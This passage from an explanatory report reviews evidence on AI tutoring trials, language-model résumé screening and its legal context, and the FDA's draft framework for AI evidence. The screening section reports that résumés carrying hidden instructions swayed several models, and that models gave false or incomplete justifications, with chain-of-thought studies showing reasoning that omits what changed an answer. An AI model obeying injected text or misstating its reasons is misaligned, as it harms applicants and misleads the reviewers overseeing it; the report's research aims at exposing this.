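The University of Maryland built its own tutor, which draws on each course's materials. Anecdotal reports from a pilot were "pretty good", according to the university's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support*. The provost still asked for a trial before offering the tool to all 40,000 students. University researchers ran the trial, and the provost co-wrote the paper.

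The 0.37 drop in grades comes from courses where only some sections had the tutor. Across all the courses the drop was 0.29, which is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gives only the 0.37 figure for grades. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. Recorded participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90.

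In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) argues that these effects are too large to be credible, because only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor. If it harmed only those students, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37/0.15), enough to take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. At the end of the semester, only two instructors had the tool set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them directly, so the trial barely tested tutoring.

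The tutor could have harmed students who never opened it, for instance if instructors offered less help because it was available. But a chance difference between two groups of 15 instructors seems at least as likely. Final grades depend partly on how strictly each instructor marks, and recorded participation depends on how many online activities the instructor sets. In *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026), the provost said that the study had no clear findings. The university has put the wider release on hold.

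### Why the results differ

The gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee may be partly luck. If we use Tennessee's average of 0.06 per school year, the two estimates differ by about 0.20, with a margin of error of about 0.24. The trials therefore do not establish that one programme worked better than the other, although there are good reasons to think one did.

Teachers played a much larger part in Sierra Leone, where they planned each lesson around the tutor. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also suggests that involving teachers helps. When instructors designed their own uses of AI, their students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59. The trial compared each class with earlier results, which helps account for strict and lenient markers, and mostly used supervised paper exams. It is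 better evidence about AI in university teaching than the Maryland trial.

However, adult support does not guarantee learning. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reading tutor in elementary schools, with and without a person there to help. Oreopoulos and Low, citing it, note that human support increased use of the tutor but did not raise achievement.

The amount of use only partly fits the pattern. In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the planned 12 hours, whereas voluntary use of educational software is often around 5%. Low use can explain a small effect in Tennessee, but not the fall in grades in Maryland. It is also unclear how much each extra hour helps. The Sierra Leone report estimates that completing 12 hours raised scores by 0.38, but its estimate of 0.016 per hour implies only 0.19 for 12 hours. The larger figure is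 probably too high because it is calculated as if only pupils who reached 12 hours had learned anything from Gemini.

The results probably depend a good deal on what the comparison group received. The comparison pupils in Sierra Leone, which is short of qualified teachers, had ordinary lessons. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, the comparison group used other practice software in at least some sessions, so Khan Academy had less room to show a benefit. Maryland students without the university's tutor could use ChatGPT or any other chatbot.

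To find out what the AI adds, researchers have to compare the same software with and without it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 6,000 pupils in the same Tennessee district. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, the most encouraging result was a marginally significant gain for pupils who had AI help and had to master an exercise before moving on. The Sierra Leone trial had no such comparison, so some of its gain may come from the tablets, the work in pairs or the more structured lessons.

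An AI tutor can improve the work students do with it without improving what they can do alone. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students on a mathematical proof course who got earlier access to an AI assistant handed in better homework. On an exam without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the other students averaged 71.5, a difference that could easily be chance. But in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI than those who had studied without it, and the benefit remained a week later.

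Both school trials measured learning with separate tests, while Maryland's final grades may include coursework that students did with a chatbot's help. That makes the grades a poor measure of learning, but such help would tend to raise them, so it does not explain the drop.

### Trials that outlast the model

A common objection to trials like these is that the model is out of date before the results appear. The Maryland trial tested GPT-4o in autumn 2025 and published its results a year later. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro after six weeks, so the trial cannot show how well either version teaches on its own. Google has since released Gemini 4.

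The Google team let the update go ahead because schools would also get whatever version was current. It was testing a way of teaching, in which teachers plan the lesson and pupils work in pairs, and this stays the same when the model changes. The Tennessee results support this reasoning. Pupils there ignored the tutor when they made mistakes, and a model that explains fractions better does not help pupils who never ask it questions. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils used it.

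The reply is weaker when an update changes how pupils and the tutor interact. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to take a more active part when pupils practise. Oreopoulos and Low think that voice or an ability to watch pupils work might engage more of them, but their trial cannot show whether either would.

Short trials reduce the delay, but eight weeks is too short to show whether pupils remember the material a year later. *StudentBench* adds new models as they come out, but tests them outside the classroom. A school could use a trial to choose how to teach with a tutor, then check a sample of conversations after each update. If the share of replies that give the solution outright rose from 2% to 30%, the Sierra Leone result would no longer be a good guide to what the school's pupils would learn.

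## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer testing a screening model never learns how rejected applicants would have done the job. In a tutoring trial, by contrast, researchers can test every pupil at the end, including those who were not tutored.

### Why past hiring decisions are a poor answer key

Some evaluations check whether a model agrees with recruiters' ratings or picks the people an employer hired. A high score shows only that the model imitates recruiters, who make mistakes and can be biased. In a 2004 experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to American employers. Résumés with White-sounding names got about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names. A model tested against decisions like these would score higher by copying the employers' bias than by correcting it.

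Job performance would be a better standard for scoring a model, but employers have performance data only for the people they hired, who are not typical of those who applied. If a firm has always required a degree, it cannot tell from its records how applicants without one would have done. Public collections of résumés have another problem, which is that the model may have already seen them in training.

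Companies that sell screening tools have published little evidence that the tools work. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 review which found that only one of 18 companies selling automated assessments of job applicants had published validation studies of its models.

### Pairs with a known right answer

Castleman and colleagues construct the résumés themselves so that they don't have to rely on past decisions. They have a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in a real job advertisement, then write a base résumé with exactly the required ones. They remove one, two or three of these to make a weaker candidate, and add one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. One candidate in each pair has all the other's qualifications and at least one more, so nobody has to decide which qualifications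 matter most.

To make a different kind of pair, the team rewords the base résumé without changing its qualifications, then gives the two versions different names, or awards and memberships that indicate race or gender. The two candidates are equally qualified, so a model should abstain if it is allowed to.

The study measures *criterion validity*, the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better-qualified candidate, and *discriminant validity*, the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. Both measures are needed because a model that always declined to choose would have a discriminant validity of 1 but a criterion validity of 0.

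One of the advertisements asked for a degree in a technical field "or equivalent practical experience". One résumé listed a computer science degree from Harvard and the other listed no education. In the study, a model scored 1 for choosing the graduate and 0 for anything else. Seven of eight models abstained and scored 0. If both résumés had listed the degree and differed only in the candidate's name, a model would have scored 1 for abstaining.

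This example also shows that the answer key is imperfect. The advertisement accepts experience in place of a degree, so if the other applicant had enough experience, the two were equally qualified and the seven models were right. In another pair, the stronger candidate's only advantage was a sentence claiming "technical curiosity" and a passion for following industry trends. Six of nine models abstained, and a sceptical recruiter might have done the same. But few pairs depended on such soft skills, and the team found only four minor errors when it checked 80 pairs by hand.

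### How nine models did

The team built 6,809 pairs, mainly from 186 advertisements for 25 job titles, most of them in technology and sales. It also tested smaller sets of nurse practitioner, financial analyst and wind turbine technician jobs. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025 and have all since been replaced by newer ones. They include the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as several small models that do not reason at length.

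Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest criterion validity, at 0.96. The table shows results for seven of the models. The ranges arise because two models, Claude and Gemini, wrote the résumés.

| Model | Chose the better candidate, one qualification apart | Chose the better candidate, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs, software engineers | Abstained on equal pairs, nurse practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
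| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on pairs of equally qualified candidates only because it abstains readily. It also abstained on many pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. Llama 3.1 8B abstained too rarely, picking a candidate in about four-fifths of the equal pairs.

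For most models, over 90% of the failures on unequal pairs were abstentions. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 4% of these pairs and chose the weaker candidate in 7% of those failures, or about 0.3% of the pairs. An employer can deal with abstentions by having a person read both résumés. If its software forces the model to choose, the employer won't see which pairs need that review.

Even infrequent errors accumulate over many comparisons. Suppose an employer runs a knockout tournament in which a model compares 256 applicants in pairs, and one applicant is clearly better than the rest. That applicant must win eight comparisons in a row to finish first. If the model's errors are independent, the chance of this is about 72% when the model gets 96% of pairs right, and 43% when it gets 90% right. Claude gets roughly 90% right when a single qualification separates the candidates.

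The results also depended on the prompt and the résumés. When a person reworded the prompt, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software jobs fell from 0.96 to 0.69, and it abstained on 89% of equal pairs, up from 37%. When the team used real résumés from a Reddit forum, edited to control the qualifications, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average. The employer therefore needs to test its own prompt on résumés like those it receives.

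### Matching the advertisement and doing the job

Castleman and colleagues use "criterion validity" in an unusual way. In employment testing, the term normally means that test scores correlate with a later outcome, such as supervisors' ratings or sales. The 0.96 shows that Claude Sonnet 4 usually identified the applicant who better matched the advertisement, but not that the applicants it chose would have been better at the job.

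A model that follows the job advertisement perfectly can still turn away good applicants if the advertisement is wrong, for example if the firm asks for a degree that makes no difference to the work. The study also treats every qualification as equally important and every claim on a résumé as true.

Real applicants seldom form such neat pairs either. If an advertisement lists ten qualifications and each applicant has an independent 50% chance of having each one, one applicant would have everything the other has and more in only about 11% of pairs. In nearly all the others, each has something the other lacks, and the employer has to judge which qualifications matter more. The test doesn't cover that judgement. Like GDPval's side-by-side comparisons, it also doesn't show whether either candidate is good enough.

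Castleman and colleagues accept that their measures are necessary but not sufficient for validity. The test is useful for ruling models out, because a model that fails to notice a missing qualification is a poor screener. To show that a model selects good employees, an employer would have to follow up the people it hired, ideally including some whom the model had rated low.

### Six ways to ask for a judgement

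An employer can ask a model to pass or fail applicants, score them or rank them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) adapted the Princeton team's method to test whether the choice matters. They used 14 Indian job descriptions in information technology, law, medicine, hospital management and education. For each job, they made a base résumé, seven versions with required qualifications removed and seven with preferred ones added, for a total of 210 résumés.

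Four openly available models judged each résumé 20 times. Besides a pass-or-fail decision, the researchers asked for a rating from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four.

The researchers also had 15 specialists compare pairs of résumés. About 80% of their judgements matched the intended order, which supports the design, but the specialists disagreed with the answer key in the other fifth of cases.

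Removing required qualifications lowered the model's average score much more often than its average pass-or-fail verdict. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the average fell after the researchers removed one or three qualifications.

| Model | Pass or fail, one removed | Pass or fail, three removed | Score, one removed | Score, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
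| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 2 | 11 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 | 14 |

The comparison somewhat favors scores over verdicts, because any fall in a score counts, however small. A score that fluctuated randomly would fall in about seven of the 14 jobs, while a steady verdict would not change in any of them. But random fluctuation is very unlikely to produce 13 or 14 falls. Also, the base résumé had only the required qualifications, so removing three of them should have changed a pass to a fail.

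A score is also of little use until the employer chooses a cutoff. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were missing, yet it passed both versions of the application every time. The cutoff that best reproduced each model's own verdicts ranged from 53 to 73. A score of 60 can therefore be a pass from one model and a fail from another, so an employer that replaces its model can't keep the old cutoff. Even a cutoff that matches a model's verdicts may be wrong, because the verdicts themselves may be wrong.

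A checklist that has the model report each qualification separately does not reliably catch missing ones. All four models reliably noticed added qualifications, but when a required one was missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A hospital that used such a checklist to confirm that applicants hold a licence would need a person or a database to check the model's answers.

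The order of the résumés affected which candidate the models chose. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last. If the employer's software always presents applicants alphabetically, people with names late in the alphabet could gain a steady advantage. Running each comparison in both orders and treating contradictory answers as a tie would remove this advantage, but would double the number of comparisons the model has to run.

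Text inside a résumé could also sway decisions. Some applicants include instructions for the screening model, and several of the models followed such instructions. Safeguards that separate the employer's rules from the applicant's material reduced this, though they worked better for some models than for others. An employer should include résumés with such instructions in its own tests.

### Why studies of name bias disagree

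Roy and colleagues found little or no name bias overall when they put different names on the same résumés. Scores and shortlisting showed no statistically significant difference between surnames associated with India's constitutionally protected Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes and other surnames. A parallel test used 400 first names associated with five American racial and ethnic groups. Three of the models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29 significant differences. For one surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

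Scores for the same résumé could differ widely between names even without a pattern across groups. GPT-OSS-120B scored one software résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. The cutoff that best matched this model's verdicts was 73, so Duraisamy would have passed and Nadar would have failed, although the résumé lacked the same two required qualifications under both names. Such differences went in both directions, which suggests unreliability more than prejudice against a group, but the rejected applicant is treated unfairly in either case.

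Earlier studies did find bias. Roy and colleagues cite research reporting racial and gender disparities when GPT models ranked résumés and when search software matched résumés to jobs. They also cite a large 2025 experiment in which several models gave higher scores to candidates with women's names, and lower scores to those with Black men's names, when qualifications were comparable. By contrast, Castleman and colleagues found that when awards or memberships revealed race and gender, models picked White men over an equally qualified candidate 14% of the time, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and White women. When only names differed, the gap almost disappeared (10% against 11–12%).

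This is probably partly because developers have trained newer models to avoid bias against minorities. Castleman and colleagues suspect this training has overcorrected in some models. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups when it had to choose, so overcorrection isn't inevitable.

The way researchers ask for a judgement also affects the results. A small preference may never show up in a pass-or-fail judgement, but it can decide a forced choice between equally qualified applicants. Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which ties and preferences for one position in the résumé order were as large as the demographic effects it was meant to measure. Researchers who always put one group's résumés first could mistake an order effect for demographic bias.

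Realistic detail may reveal bias that a simple test misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions to avoid bias stopped working once they added details such as the company's culture and a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates.

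A small study can miss a small gap between groups. Using the same résumé under different names makes a gap much easier to detect, but 80 names per résumé could still be too few. A finding of no significant bias is therefore weak evidence that a model treats groups equally, especially for jobs or countries the researchers did not test.

### Stated reasons as evidence

A reasoning model can generate a page of reasons for rejecting an applicant, and an employer may want to use them to show that the decision was fair. Castleman and colleagues read some of the models' short justifications in their study and found cases where a model described two candidates as equal, then chose one for "better formatting" although the formatting was much the same. Anyone with both résumés could see that this reason was false. It is harder to tell whether a true statement about a résumé actually caused the decision.

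Roy and colleagues compared the model's decisions and reasons before and after someone tried to influence it, either through a request it should have refused or through text in the résumé. In 93 of 2,191 comparisons, the decision changed to what that person wanted, and every time the justification had a new problem. In one case, the model changed a qualification from "not met" to "met" although the résumé was the same. New problems appeared in only eight of the 2,098 comparisons in which the decision did not change.

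The perfect match in those 93 cases is less surprising than it sounds, because the applicant's qualifications had not changed. A model that reversed its decision had to misdescribe them, contradict itself or state that it had followed an improper instruction. A reviewer who reads only the model's explanation may see a consistent argument for the wrong decision, but can find the error by checking the explanation against the résumé. The study did not test whether explanations reflected the models' internal reasoning.

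In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Newer models may mention hints more often, but the results show that a chain of thought can leave out something that changed the answer. Karvonen and Marks likewise found that models could make biased hiring decisions with no sign of the bias in their chain of thought.

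Reasoning text can still alert an employer to a possible problem, for example if a model writes that it rejected someone because of a career break. If the text doesn't mention the break, that is much weaker evidence that the break played no part. To find out, the employer can remove the break from the résumé, run both versions several times and see whether the decision changes. Both résumé studies use this approach, which works even if the model's explanations are inaccurate.

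### What US law asks of employers

Unlike the EU with its AI Act, the United States has no single set of testing duties for hiring systems. Employers face a mix of federal, state and city rules, most of which focus first on whether a tool treats groups differently and only then, if at all, on whether it selects good employees.

| Rules | Must the employer show that the tool selects well? | Must it compare selection rates? |
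|---|---|---|
| Federal selection guidelines | Yes, if the tool has an adverse impact on a group | Yes |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | No | Yes, through an independent audit |
| California's civil-rights rules | Only to defend a tool that has an adverse impact | No, but testing can count as evidence |
| California's privacy rules | Only to use an exception for hiring tools | No |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | No | No |

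Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act requires an employer to show that a practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to show this. The guidelines generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If a model passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.70, so the employer has to justify the tool.

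The guidelines accept evidence that scores correlate with job performance, that the test samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. Results like those of Castleman and colleagues could show that a model applies the advertised requirements, but the employer would still have to show that those requirements matter for the job. If the model passed 42% of women, the ratio would be 0.84, and the guidelines would not normally require any of this evidence.

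The federal standard may be about to weaken. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office called selection procedures "presumptively job-related" and said an employer need only show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Employers might then be able to defend a tool by showing a plausible link to the job, without studying the tool itself. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, which are probably the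 same ones.

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and the employer publishes the results by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum ratio. A tool that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1 if the audit covered enough people, because every group would be selected at about the same rate.

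California adopted two relevant sets of rules in 2025. Its civil-rights rules, in force since that October, apply existing discrimination law to automated hiring tools. They don't require an audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. An employer whose tool has an adverse impact can defend it as job-related.

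From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy rules on automated decisions require a business to let people opt out or appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only when no person meaningfully reviews a tool's output. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that a business need not offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses a hiring tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This gives employers a reason to collect evidence that a tool works. But "works" could mean that the tool follows the advertisement or that it predicts performance, and these need very different tests.

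Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law shifts from risk-management duties and impact assessments towards disclosure and consumer rights, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act*, 2026), and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

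Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires employers to tell applicants when a tool will materially influence a hiring decision. Scores and rankings can count as material influence, but a summary that makes no recommendation does not. Employers must send rejected applicants a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days. Applicants can also correct wrong personal data and ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights may expose individual mistakes, but an employer can respect all of them without measuring how well its tool selects applicants. State discrimination law still applies, and complying with the new law is not a defence against a discrimination claim.

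The details were still unsettled in the autumn. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asks on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The state had said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objects that this promise isn't binding.

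Colorado requires that the human reviewer have authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply default to the tool's output. The last condition matters because, in an experiment Roy and colleagues cite, a model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. The model's own explanation could omit the factor that decided the case, so tests that change one detail of a résumé at a time would give the reviewer a better account.

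## The US drug regulator's draft framework for AI evidence

American employers can often use a hiring tool without showing that it selects good employees. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds drug companies to a stricter standard. It approves a drug only on evidence that the drug is safe and effective, and some of that evidence now comes from AI. In January 2025 the FDA announced its first guidance on AI in drug development, citing its experience since 2016 with more than 500 submissions that had AI components.

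The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that companies use to produce information on a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery, the agency's own software, and office work that has no effect on patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study. A company could therefore have a reasoning model draft its application without following the framework, but the framework would apply if the model decided which trial participants had suffered a side effect. The guidance is advice, so a company may take another approach that satisfies the law.

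### Seven steps for one decision

The FDA wants companies to establish a model's *credibility*, which it defines as trust, backed by evidence, in the model's performance for a particular context of use. Its example is an imaginary Drug A that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, who could go home instead.

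| Step | What the company does | Drug A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Question of interest | States the question or decision that the model will help with | Which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in hospital? |
| 2. Context of use | Describes the model's role and any other evidence that will inform the decision | The model sorts participants using baseline characteristics and lab values, and nothing else decides who goes home |
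| 3. Model risk | Rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision | Both are high, so the model risk is high |
| 4. Plan | Describes the model, its data and training, and how it will be tested | Test the model on participants from a different trial, with a pass mark for the share of reactions it must catch |
| 5. Execution | Carries out the plan, ideally after discussing it with the FDA | Run the tests |
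| 6. Documentation | Reports the results and any departures from the plan | Explain, for example, why the analysis left out a hospital with incomplete lab records |
| 7. Adequacy | Judges, as the FDA also may, whether the evidence is good enough for this use | Send low-risk participants home, add a safeguard or drop the model |

The FDA's example stops at the third step, so the details given here for the last four steps illustrate what it asks for.

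Under the plan, the company describes the model's inputs, outputs and design, and explains where its training data came from and why they suit the task. It tests the finished model on separate data and gives a confidence interval with every performance figure. If people will act on the model's output, the company has to test how well the people and the model perform together. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little of this.

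If a model falls short at the last step, the company can add other evidence to the decision, test more rigorously, add training data, introduce controls or change its modelling approach. It can also narrow the model's use or abandon that use.

### How influence and consequence set the risk

*Model influence* is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. *Decision consequence* is how bad the result of a wrong decision could be and how likely that result is. The company rates the two separately, and the model risk rises with either. Adding a second source of evidence can lower the model's influence but not the consequence, which depends only on the question.

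Suppose Drug A's company adds a blood test a few hours after the dose and sends participants home only if the model and the test both indicate low risk. A mistake could still kill someone, so the consequence remains high. If the FDA agreed that the model's influence was now low, the model risk would fall from high to medium. The company could then set a less demanding pass mark for the model and describe it in less detail.

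To illustrate how much test data this could save, suppose that 5% of participants have the reaction and the company wants to send home no more than one of them for every 1,000 people in the trial. A model working alone would have to catch 98% of reactions. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the company would need to test the model on 149 reactions without a miss, which would take about 3,000 participants. If a blood test catches 90% of reactions, and its misses are independent of the model's, the model has to catch only 80%, because 20% of 10% is 2%. The company could then demonstrate the model's 80% with 14 reactions and the blood test's 90% with 29, again without a miss.

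The saving depends on the model and the blood test making unrelated mistakes. If both tend to miss people whose reactions start late, the combination will catch fewer than 98%. Testing the combination directly would avoid this assumption but would again require 149 reactions. Lowering a model's influence therefore saves the most when good evidence for the other safeguard already exists.

The FDA's second example has the same weakness. A manufacturer of an injectable Drug B uses an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images, and also measures a sample from each batch by another method. A wrong fill could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the FDA rates the model's influence as low because of the sample, and so rates the model risk as medium. A sample can reveal a fault that affects a whole batch, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If one vial in 1,000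 were underfilled and the manufacturer measured 50, it would have only about a 5% chance of measuring a bad one. The AI system would be almost the only check for rare faults, so the FDA seems to underrate its influence.

### Why the question comes before the accuracy

A model can predict its data accurately and still predict the wrong outcome for the decision at hand. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether language models detect this problem when asked to build a risk model. In one setting, child-welfare hotline workers deciding which reports to investigate need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody steps in. But the records include many children whom the agency helped, and that help may have prevented another report.

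For example, children in group A might have a 60% chance of another report without help and 20% with it. If workers investigated and helped 75% of them, the records would show another report for only 30%. In group B, the chance might be 40% without help and 20% with it. If workers helped only 10% of these children, the records would show another report for 38%. A model that reproduced the records perfectly would rank group B as more urgent, although group A is in more danger without help.

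In the study's notation, X is what the agency knows about a child, Y is the recorded outcome and Y(0) is the outcome without intervention. The workers need the expected outcome without intervention, E[Y(0) | X], but a model trained on all the records estimates the expected recorded outcome, E[Y | X]. The simplest remedy is to train the model only on the records of children whose cases the agency did not investigate.

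The other two settings were a programme for patients with complex health needs and a job-training scheme. Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic seven versions of each request, with differing amounts of guidance, and repeated each version 30 times. They did not run the code the models wrote. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the code targeted the outcome without intervention. An author checked 105 of its verdicts on the newer models' responses and agreed with 104. The table shows how often the code had the right target, first for six models tested in August 2026 and then for five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

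| What the prompt contained | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description only | 0%, then 23% | 0%, then 2% | 20%, then 78% |
| Plain account of how the intervention affects outcomes and how people will use the predictions | 51%, then 100% | 57%, then 99% | 51%, then 99% |
| Formal target and the assumption behind it | 93%, then 100% | 96%, then 100% | 99%, then 100% |
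| Target, assumption and method | 99%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 99%, then 100% |

The newer models needed only a plain account of the situation to correct the code. Without that account, they often identified the problem but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of their child-welfare responses, although most of those responses warned that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. An analyst could use the warning to fix the code, but would get the wrong ranking by copying only the code.

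The results without guidance partly reflect ambiguous instructions, since a model that predicts the recorded outcome is doing what the prompt literally asked. The healthcare figure is also less alarming than it sounds, because only about 0.9% of those patients had enrolled in the programme and ignoring its effect would change the average prediction very little. The models may have done best on the job-training data because those data are well known among researchers who study this problem.

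Code with the right target can still give wrong answers. The remedy assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the workers' decision and the outcome. If workers investigated when a caller sounded frightened but didn't record it, the remaining children would be safer than their files suggest, and the model would underestimate the risk for others. When prompted to train on the uninvestigated or unenrolled cases, the newer models stated any such assumption in only 21% of the responses that had the right target, and the older models in 2.4%. Human analysts may not make up for this omission. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour.

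The FDA's example has a similar problem. Everyone in Drug A's earlier trials stayed in hospital, so if staff treated early symptoms before they became dangerous, the data would make some participants look safer than they would be at home. The company can't train the model on people who went home, because nobody did. It could have the model predict whether the reaction starts rather than how severe it becomes, because monitoring probably doesn't affect whether it starts. The company would need to make that choice in the first two steps, because it couldn't detect the mistake from any accuracy figure calculated from the hospital data.

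### Models that the company did not train

The framework is easier to apply to a model that a company builds from its own trial data than to a general-purpose reasoning model. The FDA asks companies that start from a pre-trained model to specify the data used to train it and how they obtained or developed the model. A company that rents a commercial model usually cannot find out what data the developer used. The FDA asks for such details only "as applicable" and in proportion to the risk, so it is unclear whether it would accept good test results instead.

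One use of AI that the FDA mentions is processing reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. A company that wants a reasoning model to pick out the serious reports could avoid contamination by testing it on reports that arrived after the model's release. The company could also check directly whether the model misses more serious reports about children or older patients, instead of inferring this from the training data. These tests would give the FDA much of the information it wants from a description of the training data. They would provide little information about rare kinds of report that the test set didn't include, so the case for asking about training data is stronger when a single missed report could be fatal.

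Changes to a model's version matter less for a one-off analysis. The FDA says it typically assesses fixed data from a given point in time, and a company can keep the model's outputs and record which version produced them. A model that reads reports every day needs what the FDA calls life cycle maintenance, in which the company monitors performance, decides in advance what will trigger a new test, and repeats parts of its plan when a change is large enough.

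This is difficult if a supplier updates the model without notice or withdraws the version that the company tested. In the Sierra Leone tutoring trial, Google changed the model after six weeks. A drug company could ask the supplier for a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal. It could also regularly test the model on reports with known answers to detect unannounced changes. The draft does not settle how much retesting a new version of a rented model would need.

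### Still a draft

The guidance was still not final in autumn 2026. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-EMA Good AI Practice Guidelines in Drug Development* (2026), updated on 15 October, describes it as a nonbinding draft that is not for implementation. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the draft lists as a contact, told PharmaVoice in July that policy on companies' use of AI had not changed and that she did not expect it to change. She estimated even the fastest guidance takes about a year, which she called "very slow" for AI.

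On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency released ten joint principles. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026) calls for a clear context of use, validation in proportion to risk, tests of the complete system with its human users, and scheduled monitoring. The principles are a page or two long and set no pass marks. They also call for traceable records of where data came from, which a company using a commercial reasoning model could supply for its own test data but probably not for the model's training data.

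### Elsa, the agency's own assistant

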